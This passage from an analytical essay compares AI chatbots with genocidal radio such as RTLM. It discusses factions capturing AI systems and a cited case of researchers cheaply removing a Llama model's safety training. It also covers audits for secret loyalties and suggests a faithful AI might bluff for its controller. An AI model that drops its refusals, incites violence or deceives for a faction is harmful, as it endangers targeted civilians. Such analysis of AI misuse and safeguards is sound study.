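At that point the system does more than persuade, and the measured effects of radio become a poor guide. The estimate for RTLM covers only what broadcasting added, so there is no reason to expect the effect of a system that also helps to organise the killing to be near a tenth of the total. Better precedents would be the card indexes, census offices and police forces that states have used to find their victims.

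### Questions, rivals and refusals

Chatbot users can ask for evidence or for the other side's account, which RTLM's listeners could not easily do. In one experiment, an AI's answers weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a chatbot controlled by a faction would answer as the faction wished. It might have been trained only on the faction's account, and participants in the experiments were bad at telling false claims from true ones.

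Asking a captured chatbot questions could also be dangerous. A man who tried to check a claim by asking whether his neighbours were really traitors would reveal his doubt to the chatbot's controller, who could put him on a list. The Italian fascists, by contrast, had to catch people in the act of listening to the BBC, because a radio set does not transmit what its owner hears.

A user who distrusts one AI system can often try another, but a faction that holds state power can block foreign systems and license only its own. Even so, it might find models that people can download and run on their own computers as hard to keep out as Duke George found pamphlets from Wittenberg. Rival systems help only the people who use them, and someone who already hates the other side may choose an AI that agrees with him. Rival broadcasts can also make their listeners more hostile, as Serbian radio did in Croatia.

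An AI system can be trained to decline incitement, whoever asks for it, but a press or a transmitter cannot. The nearest precedent is a station whose managers refuse to broadcast calls for murder, as Radio Rwanda's did until April 1994. Unlike those managers, an AI system cannot be frightened by the murder of colleagues.

A controller can retrain the model, though. According to Baele, people with technical skills easily get round existing safeguards, and nobody can control what users do with powerful models they can freely download and modify. He cites researchers who cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama models. A built-in refusal therefore works best against a faction that only rents the system, without access to its inner workings. Against a faction that owns a copy, it may only cause a delay, as Radio Rwanda's moderate managers did.

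Davidson and his co-authors recommend combining refusals with other measures. AI projects should have rules against helping with a coup, let auditors search their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. These measures would make it harder for one faction to capture everything, but they must all be in place before a faction gains the power to cancel them.

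### Three announcers for one station

Imagine a station like RTLM in a country at civil war. Its owners belong to a faction with its own militia, and they replace their announcers with an AI system. The system could take three forms:

- The obedient announcer does whatever the station asks.
- The restricted announcer obeys the station, but within a ban on incitement that the owners cannot remove.
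- The listener's announcer serves each listener's considered interests, meaning what he would want if he had accurate information and time to think.

The owners ask the system to name a schoolteacher who is hiding in a church, to report a rebel massacre that never happened, and to broadcast true news selected to make the rebels look like the only killers.

| Request | Obedient announcer | Restricted announcer | Listener's announcer |
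|---|---|---|---|
| Name a target | Complies | Refuses, if it understands the request | Refuses for most listeners |
| Report a false atrocity | Complies | Depends on the wording of the ban | Refuses, if it can find out that the report is false |
| Give true but selective news | Complies | Complies | Adds missing facts, but has no clear rule for choosing them |

The restricted announcer should refuse if its owners ask it to tell listeners where to find and kill the teacher. The owners could disguise the request by asking it to announce that there is "work" to do at the church. To recognize the request, the announcer would need to know that "work" had come to mean killing, as the judges in Ruggiu's case did.

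A less obvious problem is that an announcer who serves the listener could still help him harm someone else. Most people, on reflection, would not want to become murderers. But a militiaman who wants the teacher's land might still want it after careful thought, and the teacher may not be one of the listeners whose interests count. An AI that serves each user well can cause the same harm, so it would also need a ban on incitement.

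**Reporting a false atrocity.** A ban limited to calls to kill would allow a false report that rebels have burned a village. Yet a false warning on Radio Rwanda preceded the killings in Bugesera in 1992. A wider ban could cover false alarms, but the system would then have to distinguish them from true ones. If all its information comes from the station, it is in much the same position as Ruggiu was when he arrived in Rwanda.

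The listener's announcer would have the same difficulty, and caution can do harm. If the rebels were burning villages, listeners in the next village would need to hear about it before anyone had confirmed the report. The announcer might do best to say where the report came from and that nobody had checked it.

**True but selective news.** Suppose that in one month the faction's militia attacks civilians 60 times and the rebels do so ten times. The owners ask for full coverage of the ten rebel attacks, with the victims' names and interviews with their families, and no mention of the other 60. Every sentence would be accurate and none would call for revenge, so the restricted announcer would comply. An inspector who checked each bulletin only for lies or incitement would find nothing wrong, so he would also have to check what the bulletins left out.

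The faction would lose little by sticking to the truth. False claims gave AI systems no extra advantage in the persuasion experiments, and a faction whose system can find hundreds of true stories about the enemy's crimes has little need to invent any.

Even the listener's announcer has no obvious rule to follow. If it reports every attack, 14% of its reports (10 out of 70) will be about the rebels. If it gives each side equal time, 50% of its coverage will be about them, and they will look as violent as the militia. A woman living near the front might mainly want to know about attacks within 20 kilometres of her home. If rebels carried out eight of those and the militia two, 80% of her news would be about rebels, which would give her a good idea of the danger nearby but a very misleading picture of the war.

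Her considered interests could support any of these choices. She needs the local news to stay alive, and she needs to know about the 60 attacks because her son is thinking of joining the militia. Whoever trains the system must decide which interest matters more, which would give them great power over public opinion during the war. Selective news is the hardest of the three requests because refusing it requires a view of what a fair account would include, and reasonable people disagree about that even in peacetime.

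Requiring the system to answer questions honestly would be a partial remedy. A listener who asked what the militia had done would then hear about the 60 attacks. The rule would not help people who never thought to ask, but it is much easier to state and check than a rule about fair selection.

The owners would also have no reason to keep the listener's announcer if they could switch to an obedient one. It could survive only if someone outside the faction controlled it. Nobody knows how much of RTLM's effect the restricted announcer would have prevented, because the estimate of 51,000 participants covers everything the station broadcast and does not separate calls for murder from frightening news or popular music.

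### When both sides have faithful systems

Suppose the rebels have an equally capable AI that is just as faithful to them. Whether the two AIs' effects cancel out depends on whom each one talks to.

Imagine that each side has a million supporters and 20,000 fighters. If each side's AI persuades 1% of its own supporters to take up arms, the total number of fighters rises from 40,000 to 60,000. If each AI instead persuades half of the enemy's fighters to go home, the total falls to 20,000. Neither side gains an advantage in either case.

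Radio has both rallied people to their own side, as in the Croatian villages, and drawn fighters out of a war, as with the Lord's Resistance Army. AI could do either. People may mostly use their own side's system, which would favour recruitment. But an AI able to talk privately with a frightened enemy soldier might be better than any radio station at persuading him to desert.

Baele expects competition between states and the groups that challenge them to work like a ratchet, making the state more intrusive and the world more dangerous. Challengers adopt a new technology, and the state responds by restricting it and expanding its own surveillance. That puts the challengers at a disadvantage, so they adapt, and the state responds again. Baele draws on Charles Tilly's history of how war built European states and on Thomas Hegghammer's account of the American response to the attacks of September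 2001.

Baele thinks the ratchet has begun to turn for AI, but his evidence is weak. One of his examples of a state's response is a $2 billion research programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2018. Most of the extremist uses of AI he lists came in the 2020s, so the programme cannot have been a reaction to them. He also argues that exaggerated talk of an AI revolution drives the ratchet more than technical progress does. If so, careless comparisons of chatbots with RTLM could encourage governments to take powers they do not need.

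Faithful AI systems might also help two factions avoid fighting, which no press or transmitter could do. Suppose the factions are disputing territory worth 100 to each, and they have equal chances of winning a war that would cost each side 20. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war. An AI that served its faction well might find such a division and advise accepting it.

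The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why bargains of this kind can fail even between rational opponents. Each side has reason to bluff about its strength and may not trust the other to keep the agreement. AI might help with the first problem if both sides could verify the information the systems held, but a faithful system would also bluff for its controller if bluffing helped the controller. And some factions do not want a bargain, like the leaders of Rwanda's genocide, whom a more faithful adviser would only have helped.

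The history of printing and radio gives good reason to doubt that equal access to a medium will keep the peace, since Protestants and Catholics both had presses and still went to war. This history is almost no help in understanding an AI race in which one side's lead might grow, because owning a better transmitter did not let anyone design the next one faster. It also cannot show whether two AI systems that advise, negotiate and control weapons would make war more or less likely, because neither printing nor radio did any of those things.
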